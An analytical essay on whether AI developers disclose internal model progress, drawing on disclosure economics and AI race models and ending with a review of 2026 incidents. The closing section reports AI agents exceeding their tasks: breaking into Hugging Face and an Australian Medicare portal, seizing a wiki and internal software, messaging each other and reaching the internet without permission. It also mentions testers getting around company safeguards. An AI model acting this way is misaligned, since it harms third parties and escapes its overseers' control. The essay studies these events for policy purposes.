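Grossman distinguishes claims that buyers can easily check from those they can't. A jeweller can state the weight of a diamond, and the buyer can return it if it weighs less. But if a doctor claims to be the world's best ulcer specialist, patients can't easily check, partly because "best" is so vague.

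Most claims about unreleased models, other than mathematical proofs, are hard for outsiders to check. To check a test score, an outsider would need to run the model, and would want to know how much computing power the company used, how many attempts it made, and whether the model had seen the questions in training. Showing that a model cannot do something is even harder. If testers try to make a model hack into a bank and it fails, the model might be harmless, or the testers might have prompted it badly.

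Companies have reasons to exaggerate their progress when nobody can check. Investors and recruits are attracted to whichever company seems to be ahead, and a company might also hope to discourage its competitors. Smith notes that news of a firm's technical progress can lead competitors to produce less, although AI developers may well respond by going faster.

Exaggeration makes honest warnings less useful. If every developer can easily claim to have an extraordinary model, outsiders learn very little from the claim. A developer whose model really can break into hospital networks will then sound much like one that is trying to raise money. Bruce Schneier's suspicion of Anthropic's early hacking figures was partly about this problem.

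A company can mislead without lying by choosing what to emphasise. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the facts a salesman knows, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Similarly, a developer with ten test results might give its best three to a newspaper that has room for only three. A sceptical reader can infer that the other seven are no better than the weakest of the three, but only if they know there were ten tests, and they still cannot tell how bad the seven are.

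Different audiences can react in opposite ways to the same AI result. A high score on a hacking test impresses security companies but worries regulators. Evidence that a safeguard fails impresses almost nobody, so companies are likely to disclose frightening capabilities more readily than weak safeguards.

Managers do not hide all their bad news, however. Smith cites research showing that these models cannot explain how often managers forecast poor results. He suggests that managers may want a reputation for openness or fear lawsuits if they keep quiet. An AI company that expects a leak has a similar reason to speak first.

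### What a developer could lose, and what it could gain

A leading developer's most valuable secret is often which line of research worked. Suppose a rival with no information would need 12 months to match a breakthrough. Knowing that somebody has succeeded might save it two months, because it can stop wondering whether success is possible. Knowing the method might save it seven. These figures are made up, but they show why companies often announce a result and keep the method private, even though the announcement alone helps rivals catch up.

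Charnock and colleagues point out that information about how a company divides its computing power, or how its internal models are related, could alert competitors to a major training run long before release, and thieves might use it too. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, describes unreleased models as "crown jewels" that America's adversaries badly want to steal. Acharya and Delaney want much more transparency about these models, but in a form that protects the models from rivals and hackers.

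Disclosing a breakthrough could also lead regulators to interfere with the company's work. A regulator that learns AI agents are changing the training process with little human review may start asking questions or demand that the agents stop. For a company that expects those agents to build its next model, such interference could be worse than helping a competitor.

Disclosure can bring investment, recruits and trust. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that staff using Mythos Preview reported an average fourfold gain in productivity. That figure is impressive advertising for the model but gives rivals little help in building one.

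Disclosure can also bring useful criticism. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues. Government testers in Britain and the US found ways around safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, which helped the companies strengthen them. But the companies got this help by giving access to a few selected outsiders, and they could have had nearly all of the benefit without telling the public anything.

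Some of the benefits of announcing a breakthrough could shrink as AI improves. A company whose AI systems did most of its research would have less need to impress recruits, and one earning a great deal from its existing models would depend less on new investors.

### Why the largest breakthrough may be the hardest to disclose

Verrecchia's model is often criticized for assuming that disclosure costs every firm the same amount. A firm has little to lose by announcing a minor improvement but may lose a great deal by announcing a major breakthrough. *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined* (Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor, 2020) studies such a case, in which firms that know more than the market also face higher disclosure costs.

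An older model by Alfred Wagenhofer, which Suijs describes, shows how the best firms can stay silent. It adds an opponent, such as a rival, who acts against a firm only if they believe its quality is above a certain level. Suppose that level is 0.82, the rival's reaction costs the firm 0.6, and disclosure has no other cost. In one possible equilibrium, firms below 0.42 and above 0.82 stay silent, while those in between disclose. Investors value the silent firms at their average quality of 0.42, which is too low to provoke the rival. The very best firm, with a quality of 1, would be left with 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 if it disclosed, slightly less than the 0.42 it gets by staying silent.

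Full disclosure is also an equilibrium in this example, because investors might assume the worst about any firm that stays silent. Suijs shows that full disclosure is no longer an equilibrium if disclosure also has a fixed cost, however small. A fixed cost of 0.1 would normally keep only the lowest 20% of firms silent, but it can keep all of them silent if a rival's reaction is harmful enough.

An AI developer might keep a breakthrough secret because disclosing it could lead a competitor to copy its approach or a government to stop the project. Both reactions are more likely after a major breakthrough. A lead is also worth more if the new model can do AI research.

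The following payoffs, where zero means no change, show how two companies could both stay silent even if each wants the other to disclose. In an ordinary month, a company that discloses loses 2 and its rival gains 3. After a breakthrough, the leader loses 6 if it discloses and its rival gains 7, while the payoffs from the rival's disclosures stay the same.

| Who discloses | Leader, ordinary month | Rival, ordinary month | Leader, after a breakthrough | Rival, after a breakthrough |
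|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the leader | −2 | 3 | −6 | 7 |
| Only the rival | 3 | −2 | 3 | −2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | −3 | 5 |

A company always does better by staying silent, whatever the other does. In an ordinary month, this leaves both worse off than if they had both disclosed, in which case each would get 1. After a breakthrough, the leader would rather both stay silent than both disclose, so the two companies no longer share an interest in disclosure.

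Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview is evidence against the most pessimistic version of this argument. The model was a large advance, and the public heard about it within six weeks. But Anthropic wanted software makers to start repairing flaws, which would have been difficult to organise in secret. It could also describe what the model did without explaining how it had built it. The argument better fits the material Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

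### Could companies fix this without a law?

A company could promise to publish certain facts if its main rivals do the same. In an ordinary month, this would move both companies in the table from 0 to 1. They could also enforce it themselves, because if one stopped publishing, the other would stop too, and both would lose.

That threat fails after a breakthrough. The leader gets −3 if both companies keep the promise and 0 if both abandon it, so it would prefer that the rival retaliate. If the rival has already disclosed, the leader gets 3 by staying silent and −3 by keeping the promise, so only a penalty of more than 6 would make it disclose. The companies would have to agree on such a penalty before they knew which of them would lead. With an even chance of leading, each could expect (−3 + 5)/2 = 1 from the agreement, so both would sign. But if disclosure reduced the leader's payoff by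 9 instead of 6, each could expect −0.5, and neither would sign.

A trusted, independent evaluator could reduce several of these problems, because it can confirm that a model exists and check the company's claims about it without passing the method on to competitors. But it can help the public only if it has permission to publish something. Its agreement with the company could let it announce that a model had crossed a danger threshold, and whether the company had refused to release the results. People would then know there was something to disclose and could draw their own conclusions from a refusal. An evaluator that depends on the company for future access might still hesitate to embarrass it.

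Disclosing a result costs a firm less as time passes, because rivals catch up anyway and old secrets lose their value. Suppose the cost starts at 0.6 and halves every three months, while investors remain just as interested in the result. At first no firm discloses. After three months the cost is 0.3 and the best 40% of firms disclose, and after six months it is 0.15 and the best 70% do. A delay of that length suits methods better than dangerous capabilities, because the hospital in the earlier examples would be warned very late.

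Investors could insist on seeing a company's internal results before giving it money. They might be good at detecting exaggeration, but as part owners they would also have a reason to keep the results secret. Confidential reports to investors would not inform the public unless securities law forced the company to disclose some of the information. Promising investors compensation for concealed information could even reduce disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, found that a seller discloses less often when damages are higher or when buyers are more likely to catch the concealment. This is probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset they know little about.

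Insurers have less interest in secrecy. An insurer that would have to pay for damage by an internal model could charge its highest premium to any developer that refused to describe its models and safeguards. The safest developer would then provide the information to get a discount, followed by the next safest, and so on. This works only for developers that want insurance, and for damage an insurer could afford to cover. A policy that pays at most $1 billion gives the insurer no financial reason to care whether an accident costs $2 billion or $200 billion. The insurer might also keep everything it learned confidential.

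Competition law could limit agreements between rivals. Companies can use shared information to improve safety or to avoid competing, and the authorities may find it hard to tell the difference. *Partial Information Sharing in Cournot Oligopoly* (Jansen, 2004) found that firms and competition authorities can disagree about whether firms should commit to a disclosure policy in advance or decide what to disclose after seeing the information. The legal risk is probably lowest when each company publishes its safety results to everyone. Private talks about prices or release dates would be much riskier, and so would a joint decision to hold back new models, which would make customers wait for better products. Companies could reduce the risk by asking the authorities for guidance first, or by reporting separately to an independent body that never passes one company's plans to another.

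## Does knowing a rival's progress make firms more careful?

Anything a developer tells the public also reaches its rivals. A company that learns it is well ahead might spend longer on safety tests, while one that learns a competitor is close behind might skip some. Economists and AI researchers have built formal models of this choice, with conflicting results on whether competitors should see each other's progress.

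The three main models all assume that a careless developer can cause a disaster in which every competitor loses everything. Their results describe equilibria, which are sets of choices where no competitor would gain by changing only its own choice.

### Cutting corners to finish first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. (The earlier windfall calculation used a version of this model.) Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and some maximum. The team then chooses, once, a level of safety between 0 and 1, and its score is

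score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works. If the AI fails, there is a disaster and every team gets 0. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 minus its enmity, which measures how much it minds losing.

Two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2 will both stay at full safety if neither knows its own or its rival's capability. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds a one-point risk of disaster, which lowers its overall chance of winning safely by half a point. The two effects cancel, so the team gains nothing from the cut.

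In the next case, each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. A weak team cuts corners because it expects to lose otherwise. With these numbers, a team's safety is half its capability, so a team with a capability of 0.4 has 20% safety and one with 1.6 has 80%. The stronger team still wins, so the risk is high only when both teams are weak. On average, the chance of disaster is 33%.

If both teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. A leader with a capability of 1.9 would choose 95% safety if it knew only its own capability. If it can see that its rival is at 1.7, it chooses 20%, because with any more caution the rival could gain by cutting corners and overtaking it. The average chance of disaster rises to 42%.

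Close races are also much more common than races between two weak teams. There is a 1% chance that both teams are in the bottom tenth of the range, but a 19% chance that they are within a tenth of the range of each other.

Knowing a rival's progress does not always make disaster more likely. The table gives the chance of disaster in three cases, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

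| Case | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, maximum capability 0.4 | 60% | 82% | 73% |

In the bottom row, capability varies little, so the race depends mostly on who cuts corners most, and the teams mind losing less. Full knowledge is safer than private knowledge in this case because a leader that can see the gap knows when it can stop cutting corners, while one that knows only its own modest capability has to guard against a stronger rival. With five teams, full knowledge adds only about half a percentage point to the risk.

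Complete ignorance is always safest in this model, but frontier developers can't go back to it. In 2013 researchers had little idea how hard advanced AI would be to build or which methods would work. A company that tests its own models every week knows roughly how capable they are. The useful comparison is therefore between private and public knowledge.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest more sharing when capability matters little and enmity is low, and more secrecy otherwise. They add that secrecy can keep teams from building the trust they need to reach an agreement. Bova and colleagues, who use the same model, find that public knowledge often widens the range of profit-sharing promises that firms would accept. Public knowledge might therefore help firms agree to stop racing, even where it makes an unregulated race more dangerous.

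### When luck matters

In Armstrong's race the highest score always wins, which is a strong assumption about research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax it. Their players are two states developing a dangerous military technology. Each again chooses a safety level once, and its performance is its capability minus its safety, but better performance now only improves the odds:

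chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × lead in performance))

The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. At *m* = 0 every firm is equally likely to win the race, and when *m* is very large the better performer nearly always wins.

Revealing capabilities makes states more careful if they turn out to be far apart, because the laggard has little hope of catching up and the leader has little to fear. If they turn out to be close, they cut corners to get ahead, and how much safety they give up depends on *m*. The model's payoffs imply that two states that know they are exactly equal, with an enmity of 0.9, each choose a safety level of 2 ÷ (0.9 × *m*), up to a maximum of 1.

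| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.1 | Safety chosen by two equal rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 100% |
| 2 | 55% | 100% |
| 6 | 65% | 37% |
| 20 | 88% | 11% |
| 50 | 99% | 4% |

At *m* = 1, even perfectly matched rivals have no reason to take risks, because cutting corners barely improves their odds. In an example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. With private knowledge, much of the danger comes from weak states that assume they are behind, and making the race depend slightly more on luck does little to change their minds.

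They expect *m* to be low when nobody knows which research will work, and high when a new technology improves on an existing one. *m* has probably risen for frontier AI, because developers can now get fairly predictable gains from more computing power. Automating AI R&D could raise it further by letting a company turn a small lead into a large one. If so, the case for openness between close rivals is weaker today than it was ten years ago.

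The race is also more dangerous if the loser can cause the disaster. A state that bears only part of the blame for an accident has less reason to prevent one. Suppose winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety, enmity is 0.9, and neither state knows its capability. Each then chooses a safety level 45% lower than it would if only the winner's safety level mattered, as long as neither level is at the maximum. This version describes AI developers better, because several of them run powerful models at the same time.

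Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with Cold War history. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds by 1959. America hurried to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40. Khrushchev's boast was false, and America might have been calmer if it had known the truth. Sputnik, the first satellite, shows the opposite effect. The Soviets really were slightly ahead in 1957, and after the launch proved it, America rushed to put up its own satellite, which it did four months later.

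The missile case fits the model less well after 1961. The United States knew by then that it was far ahead, yet it had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so they are a weak test of it. The cases do suggest that an unverified boast can be worse than silence or proof, which matters for AI companies that announce breakthroughs nobody else can verify.

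### Racing or pacing

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a development speed between 0 and 1 at every moment and can see how capable the other is. Safety research raises the safety threshold, the highest level of capability that firms can handle safely, at a steady speed *g*, which is slower than a firm's top speed. If the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

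Racing means developing at full speed. Pacing means holding development back so that safety work keeps up. To see when firms prefer which, use made-up numbers and call the unit of time a year:

- A firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits by *a* = 0.3 a year.
- Its rival's progress at full speed lowers them by *b* = 0.1 a year.
- Safety advances at half of full speed, so *g* = 0.5.
- Firms discount future profits at *r* = 0.25 a year.
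- Above the threshold, disaster strikes at a constant rate of *h* a year.

Suppose the firms are level with each other and exactly on the safety threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.1 a year with no risk of disaster. The value of all those future profits, as a multiple of current annual profit, is

value of pacing = 1 ÷ (*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*)) = 1 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 6.7

If both race, profits grow twice as fast but may end at any time:

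value of racing = 1 ÷ (*r* − (*a* − *b*) + *h*) = 1 ÷ (0.05 + *h*)

Racing is worth 10 at *h* = 0.05 and 5 at *h* = 0.15. Racing and the alternative are worth the same when *h* = (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) = 0.1.

This compares what the firms get if they both race with what they get if they both pace. An equilibrium also depends on what a firm gets if it slows down alone. A leader that drops to the speed of safety while its rival races gives up (1 − *g*) × *a* = 0.15 a year of profit growth, and avoids the danger only until the rival catches up. It will slow down alone only if *h* is above 0.15.

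The possible equilibria therefore depend on the hazard:

- **Below 0.10,** racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing from this starting point is not.
- **From 0.10 to 0.15,** both are equilibria. Each firm paces if it expects the other to pace, and races if it expects a race. Both would prefer to pace if *h* is above 0.10.
- **Above 0.15,** pacing is an equilibrium, and a plan to race whatever happens is not.

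The example with *h* = 0.15 is therefore a borderline case in which firms can still get stuck racing even though pacing is worth a third more.

Even at a hazard that is low for this model, *h* = 0.05, joint racing has a 39% chance of disaster within ten years. The firms accept this risk because they can lose only their profits, while everyone else could lose far more. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted the losses to society.

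Faster safety research helps because firms then give up less growth by pacing. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the boundaries would fall to 0.04 and 0.06, and firms facing a hazard of 0.05 could sustain pacing. The firms also have to start early. At *h* = 0.12, both would rather race than wait if they are so far above the threshold that safety research would need more than about seven months to catch up. If the public hears of a capability jump half a year late, it might be asking for restraint just as the firms lose interest in it.

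### What hidden models do to restraint

So far each firm could see what its rival was doing. Fudenberg and Koh also study a delay of *L* years between building a model and deploying it. Rivals see only deployed models, and only those earn money or create risk. If one firm secretly starts to race, its rival notices after *L* years, and the rival's response takes another *L* years to reach the market.

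By the time the rival notices, the secret racer has built a lead of (1 − *g*) × *L*. The rival can then race too, but it never closes the gap if both go at full speed. The threat of a race still deters cheating because racing is dangerous, but the longer the rival takes to notice, the bigger the lead the secret racer gains before the rival responds.

At a hazard of *h* = 0.12, pacing is worth 6.7 and an immediate joint race is worth 5.9. Racing secretly is worth 6.2 if the delay is one year, which is less than pacing. If the delay is five years, it is worth 7.0, so firms stop pacing. The break-even delay is about 3.2 years. The table gives the break-even delay for other hazards, with the other numbers unchanged.

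| Hazard (*h*) | Value of joint racing | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | Pacing fails even with no delay |
| 0.10 | 6.7 | None |
| 0.11 | 6.3 | 1.4 years |
| 0.12 | 5.9 | 3.2 years |
| 0.14 | 5.3 | 9.8 years |
| 0.15 | 5.0 | Any delay |

Openness about internal models therefore matters most between 0.10 and 0.15. Below that range, firms would rather race, even with openness. From 0.15 upwards, they can keep pacing however long the delay. Racing is also an equilibrium at every delay, so even where openness makes pacing possible, it does not guarantee it.

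The direction of the effect is more credible than its size. Taken literally, these figures suggest that the delays of 2026 were fairly harmless, because developers hid their systems for only months and a three-month delay would break pacing only at hazards between 0.10 and about 0.102. But nobody has measured *a*, *b* or *h* for a real firm. In the model, a hidden system also does nothing until its owner deploys it. A real one can help build its successor, so a secret racer might gain much more than half a year of progress per year. A hidden system could also cause an accident inside the company, which would make secret racing less attractive.

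Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example through an embedded evaluator such as METR. The evaluator would need permission to tell rivals quickly if a firm sped up, because a report to the company's own board would not reassure a competitor.

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), presents a case where a little more transparency does harm. It assumes that a firm that stops development can never restart, and that its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If the news travels slowly enough, two sensible firms can race until disaster, because a firm that stops alone stays behind for a long time.

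In that paper's model, each firm is also unsure whether its rival is rational or would never stop. With very little trust, the firms race to disaster however good the monitoring is. With moderate trust, Fudenberg and Koh call transparency "double-edged". With faster news, a firm loses little by waiting for its rival to stop first, so a modest improvement in monitoring can tempt both firms to wait. A larger improvement makes early stopping sustainable again, because each firm can count on a prompt response.

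### Why the models disagree

| | Armstrong and colleagues | Emery-Xu and colleagues | Fudenberg and Koh, on pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | Two or more teams | Two states | Two firms |
| Choice | Safety, once | Safety, once | Speed, at every moment |
| What openness reveals | Everyone's capability | Everyone's capability | Capability as it changes |
| Can a rival respond to restraint? | No | No | Yes |
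| Effect of openness | More danger if enmity is high and capability matters a lot | Less danger unless small leads nearly decide the race | Makes pacing easier to sustain |

Most of the disagreement comes from whether firms can respond to each other's choices. In a race where each firm chooses only once, a firm learns how far along its rival is but not how careful it is being. It cannot reward caution or punish recklessness, so it can use the information only to decide how much safety to give up. When firms choose repeatedly, they can use the same information to check whether a rival is keeping its side of an agreement.

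Real AI companies choose repeatedly, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's analysis. But a company close to automating AI research might believe that the next few months will decide the race. It would then act as if it had only one choice left, and would be alarmed to learn that a rival was close. Openness may therefore work well for years but fail in the last months of a race, when the public would need it most.

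The effect of disclosure also depends on what is disclosed. Learning that a rival is five points behind on a benchmark gives the leader a reason to hurry, while learning that the rival finished a month of safety tests before using its model gives the leader a reason to do the same. Teams in both single-choice models cannot see each other's safety decisions, so the risks found in them apply much more to disclosing capability scores than to disclosing safety cases or incident reports.

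### Kokotajlo's change of mind

Daniel Kokotajlo used to hold roughly the view that Armstrong's model supports. In the AI Futures Project essay against secret AGI, he says he once thought openness would lead to an intense race, which somebody would win by cutting corners on safety or by using AI to seize power. He expected announcements of AGI milestones to make rivals speed up. He now thinks the race is happening anyway and that rivals will go about as fast as they can whether or not they hear about such milestones. He thinks a serious slowdown requires countries to coordinate.

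If every firm is already at full speed, an announcement can't make any of them faster. That part of his argument is sound, but firms at full speed may still be able to skip more safety tests. Companies can also find more money and computing power if they are frightened enough. His argument is most convincing if today's developers have few safety tests left to skip and few extra resources to find, and he doesn't offer much evidence that this is the case.

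Another reply is that disclosure helps rivals even if it does not frighten them. Internal test scores would show competitors which kinds of research were working and help them raise money to copy that research. Kokotajlo's point about foreign spies does not address this, since the rivals that learn most may be other American companies.

None of the three models lets firms learn a rival's methods from a disclosure. Adding this to Armstrong's race would reduce safety. If a disclosure halved the leader's advantage from 0.4 to 0.2, with an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 50% to 25%. In a race with repeated choices, learning could help, because a firm that races secretly benefits from a lasting lead. If rivals could copy its methods soon after discovering them, it would gain less from cheating.

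The size of the problem depends on how much a disclosure reveals to rivals and on what the leader would do with a longer lead. Helping rivals catch up does harm if the leader would have used the extra months for safety work. If it would have used them to build the next model, the public loses little when rivals catch up, and gains a warning. Investors and people in the industry often already have a good idea of what is happening, so rivals may learn less from an official disclosure than everyone else does.

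### Rivals abroad

A foreign rival makes restraint harder because domestic rules don't bind it and domestic evaluators can't inspect it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes competition between two economies as a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the other does. It measures a country's security as

security = own AI capability − rivalry × the other country's AI capability

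A country that pauses alone always loses by this measure. This pessimistic result follows almost directly from the choice of measure, because the formula does not include safety.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. In its model, racing carries a 15% chance of disaster, winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage.

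In a simplified version, a country that races alone is sure to win, and two countries that both hold back have even chances of winning safely later. Racing alone is worth 0.85, while mutual restraint is worth 1 minus half the winner's advantage. If the advantage is 0.2, restraint is worth 0.9, so neither country wants to break the moratorium. If the advantage is 0.6, restraint is worth 0.7, so both are tempted to break it. In either case, a country that expects the other to race will race too.

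Each country needs evidence that the other is holding back, but a race tends to hide that evidence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a contest between the United States and China would promote secrecy, leave less time for safety research and make it harder to cooperate on that research. It warns that officials who see falling behind as unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

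Mistaken fears about a foreign programme can start a race that neither side needed. Albert Einstein's warning about a German bomb helped start the American project, but he later said he would have done nothing for it if he had known Germany would fail to build one. Secrecy about AI could lead the United States and China to make the same mistake.

If American companies publish their results and Chinese companies do not, China learns how fast America is progressing, but American companies still have to guess how fast China is. Suppose two American firms believe they have a six-month lead over a Chinese competitor and agree to slow to half speed. If the competitor continues at full speed, the lead lasts a year. If the lead is actually two months, it lasts only four, and the firms may not find out until the competitor has caught up.

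Concern about China is a good argument against a long slowdown without some way to check on Chinese developers. It is a weaker argument against telling the American public what a model can do, because a developer can announce a capability without revealing the method. A developer that cited China to justify hiding safety results from its own country would need a more specific explanation.

### How real people and firms behave

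Laboratory experiments can at least test whether people react to rivals as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

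The experiment did not confirm the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Players were about as reckless when the maximum risk of a setback was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, the rival's behavior mattered more. If the rival had just played unsafe, the odds that a player would do so were 80% to 90% higher, other things being equal. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but that result was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis.

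People in the experiment copied a rival's caution as well as its recklessness, which supports showing competitors each other's safety decisions. But their reaction to falling behind is a reason for some care about showing competitors each other's progress. Every player could see the rival's moves, so the experiment did not test how people behave when progress is secret. The setbacks also hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everyone.

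Fernández Domingos and Han say that direct empirical evidence on races like this is limited. For AI companies, much of the available evidence comes from executives' statements and whatever outsiders happen to notice. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, a condition they repeated in different forms during the autumn's calls to pace development. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Firms in the middle range of hazards would talk this way, but such statements are also easy to make while nobody else is pausing.

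In an Effective Altruism Forum summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that leading AI companies regularly published their capabilities and still invested significantly in safety research. They see this as evidence against Armstrong's prediction. The evidence is weak, because nobody knows how much the same companies would have spent on safety if they had known less about each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

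A better test would be to examine what companies do just after a rival reveals a large advance. If they usually shortened their safety tests or brought a release forward, that would support Armstrong's warning. If they slowed down when a rival's evaluator confirmed that the rival had slowed, that would support Fudenberg and Koh. To run this test, outsiders would need dated records of each company's tests, internal use and release decisions, most of which companies still keep private.

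## How well has voluntary disclosure worked so far?

Companies keep most of those records private, but some became public because of the accidents of 2026. We can use these accidents to judge voluntary disclosure by whether a developer told anyone, how soon, in how much detail, and whether anyone else could check. News of an impressive capability usually gets out quickly because it attracts customers and investors. Accidents are better evidence of what companies do when disclosure is against their interests, because news of an accident mostly brings legal trouble.

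### The promise to publish safety reports

In 2023 leading AI companies promised the Biden White House that they would "publish reports for all new significant model public releases". According to Transformer, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 weeks before publishing the results of its safety tests, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card.

For those weeks, anybody could use the model, but nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had tested it for dangerous capabilities. Google's defenders could reply that the promise never required a report on the day of release. Even a report that arrives on time can have too little detail to be useful. One independent analyst praised OpenAI for publishing its biological tests of an earlier model, o1-preview, but could not tell from them whether the model met OpenAI's definition of high risk.

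The promise looks more dated now because it covers only public releases. A company can keep it and say nothing about the models it uses only internally, and those models caused most of the trouble in the worst incidents of 2026. Anthropic went further than the promise requires in April 2026, when it published a system card for Mythos Preview without making the model generally available.

### What the scorecards measure

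The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information about their main models, such as where the training data came from and how much energy training used. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025.

The assessment changed each year, so its results don't show that companies withdrew a third of what they had published. In 2023 the researchers looked for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and some companies used these to disclose facts for the first time. For 2025 the researchers revised the criteria and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek.

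The spread of scores within one year is more informative. In 2025 IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14, so a company can disclose nearly everything on the list. But IBM is not competing to build the most capable model, so its secrets are probably worth less to rivals.

The index mainly covers models that companies sell. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, asked developers about the models they use internally. One company said that outsiders finished their safety tests before broad internal use of the model began, and another said that they finished afterwards. A third had completed the external tests for hacking, scheming and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) before broad internal use, but had not completed all the other external tests by then.

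The companies' rules for internal use differed just as much. One had no formal risk requirements for internal use, while another applied the same requirements as for external release. OpenAI referred to its Preparedness Framework, which calls for extra safeguards during development only when a model reaches, or is likely to reach, the "Critical" level of danger. The company said it had no such model at the time.

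These answers are useful because few companies volunteer this information, but the institute had to take the answers on trust. It also could not make companies give specific answers. When it asked which safeguards they required for internal use, one company described a "nuanced rigorous approach" that depended on the product and the type of harm.

### The accidents of 2026

AI agents are models that can carry out a task on a computer by themselves. Several times in 2026, agents in tests or training went beyond their tasks and entered other people's systems. The table gives the dates, which are in 2026 unless noted otherwise. Dashes mark missing dates.

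| Incident | When it happened | Developer or tester found out | Those affected heard from them | Public heard | Who told the public first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | July 16, and July 21 for OpenAI's role | Hugging Face |
| An OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 23 | Australia's prime minister |
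| Anthropic's models breached three organisations | From April | – | – | July 30 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki | Spring | – | – | Early September | Reuters |
| Agents in a British government test acted against real people and organisations | By July 28 | July 28 | – | August 4 | The UK AI Security Institute |
| An OpenAI model uploaded a file so that it could cite it | October 2025 | – | – | September 16 | OpenAI |

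According to *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* in *The Indian Express*, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened.

Nobody can count the accidents that companies kept quiet about or never noticed, so the known cases probably make the industry look more open than it is.

### Slow to notice, quick to tell

Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe.

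According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, a security tool flagged odd activity inside the company's research systems on July 19. Investigators then found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed on July 20 that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its models were probably responsible and told the public on July 21. Once its security staff had made the connection, OpenAI had little room to disclose faster.

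Other people at OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. Around May 26 an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 an alert led security staff to a hacking test in which agents were doing similar things, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken control of a piece of internal software. OpenAI shut down that copy of the software and added some protections. It resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and the attack on Hugging Face began on July 11.

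OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not grasped the importance of the agents' messages. The company therefore failed partly at internal disclosure. A rule that required a report within a few days of "discovery" would have been hard to apply, because the reporting period could have started on May 26, when one team knew, or eight weeks later, when the right people did.

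OpenAI reported the software flaw much faster than it reported its agents' behavior. It told JFrog, the software's maker, on July 6, a day after it found the takeover. Security teams have reported flaws to software makers for decades and know whom to contact. In September, OpenAI pointed out that the AI industry still had no common standard for disclosing misbehavior by models.

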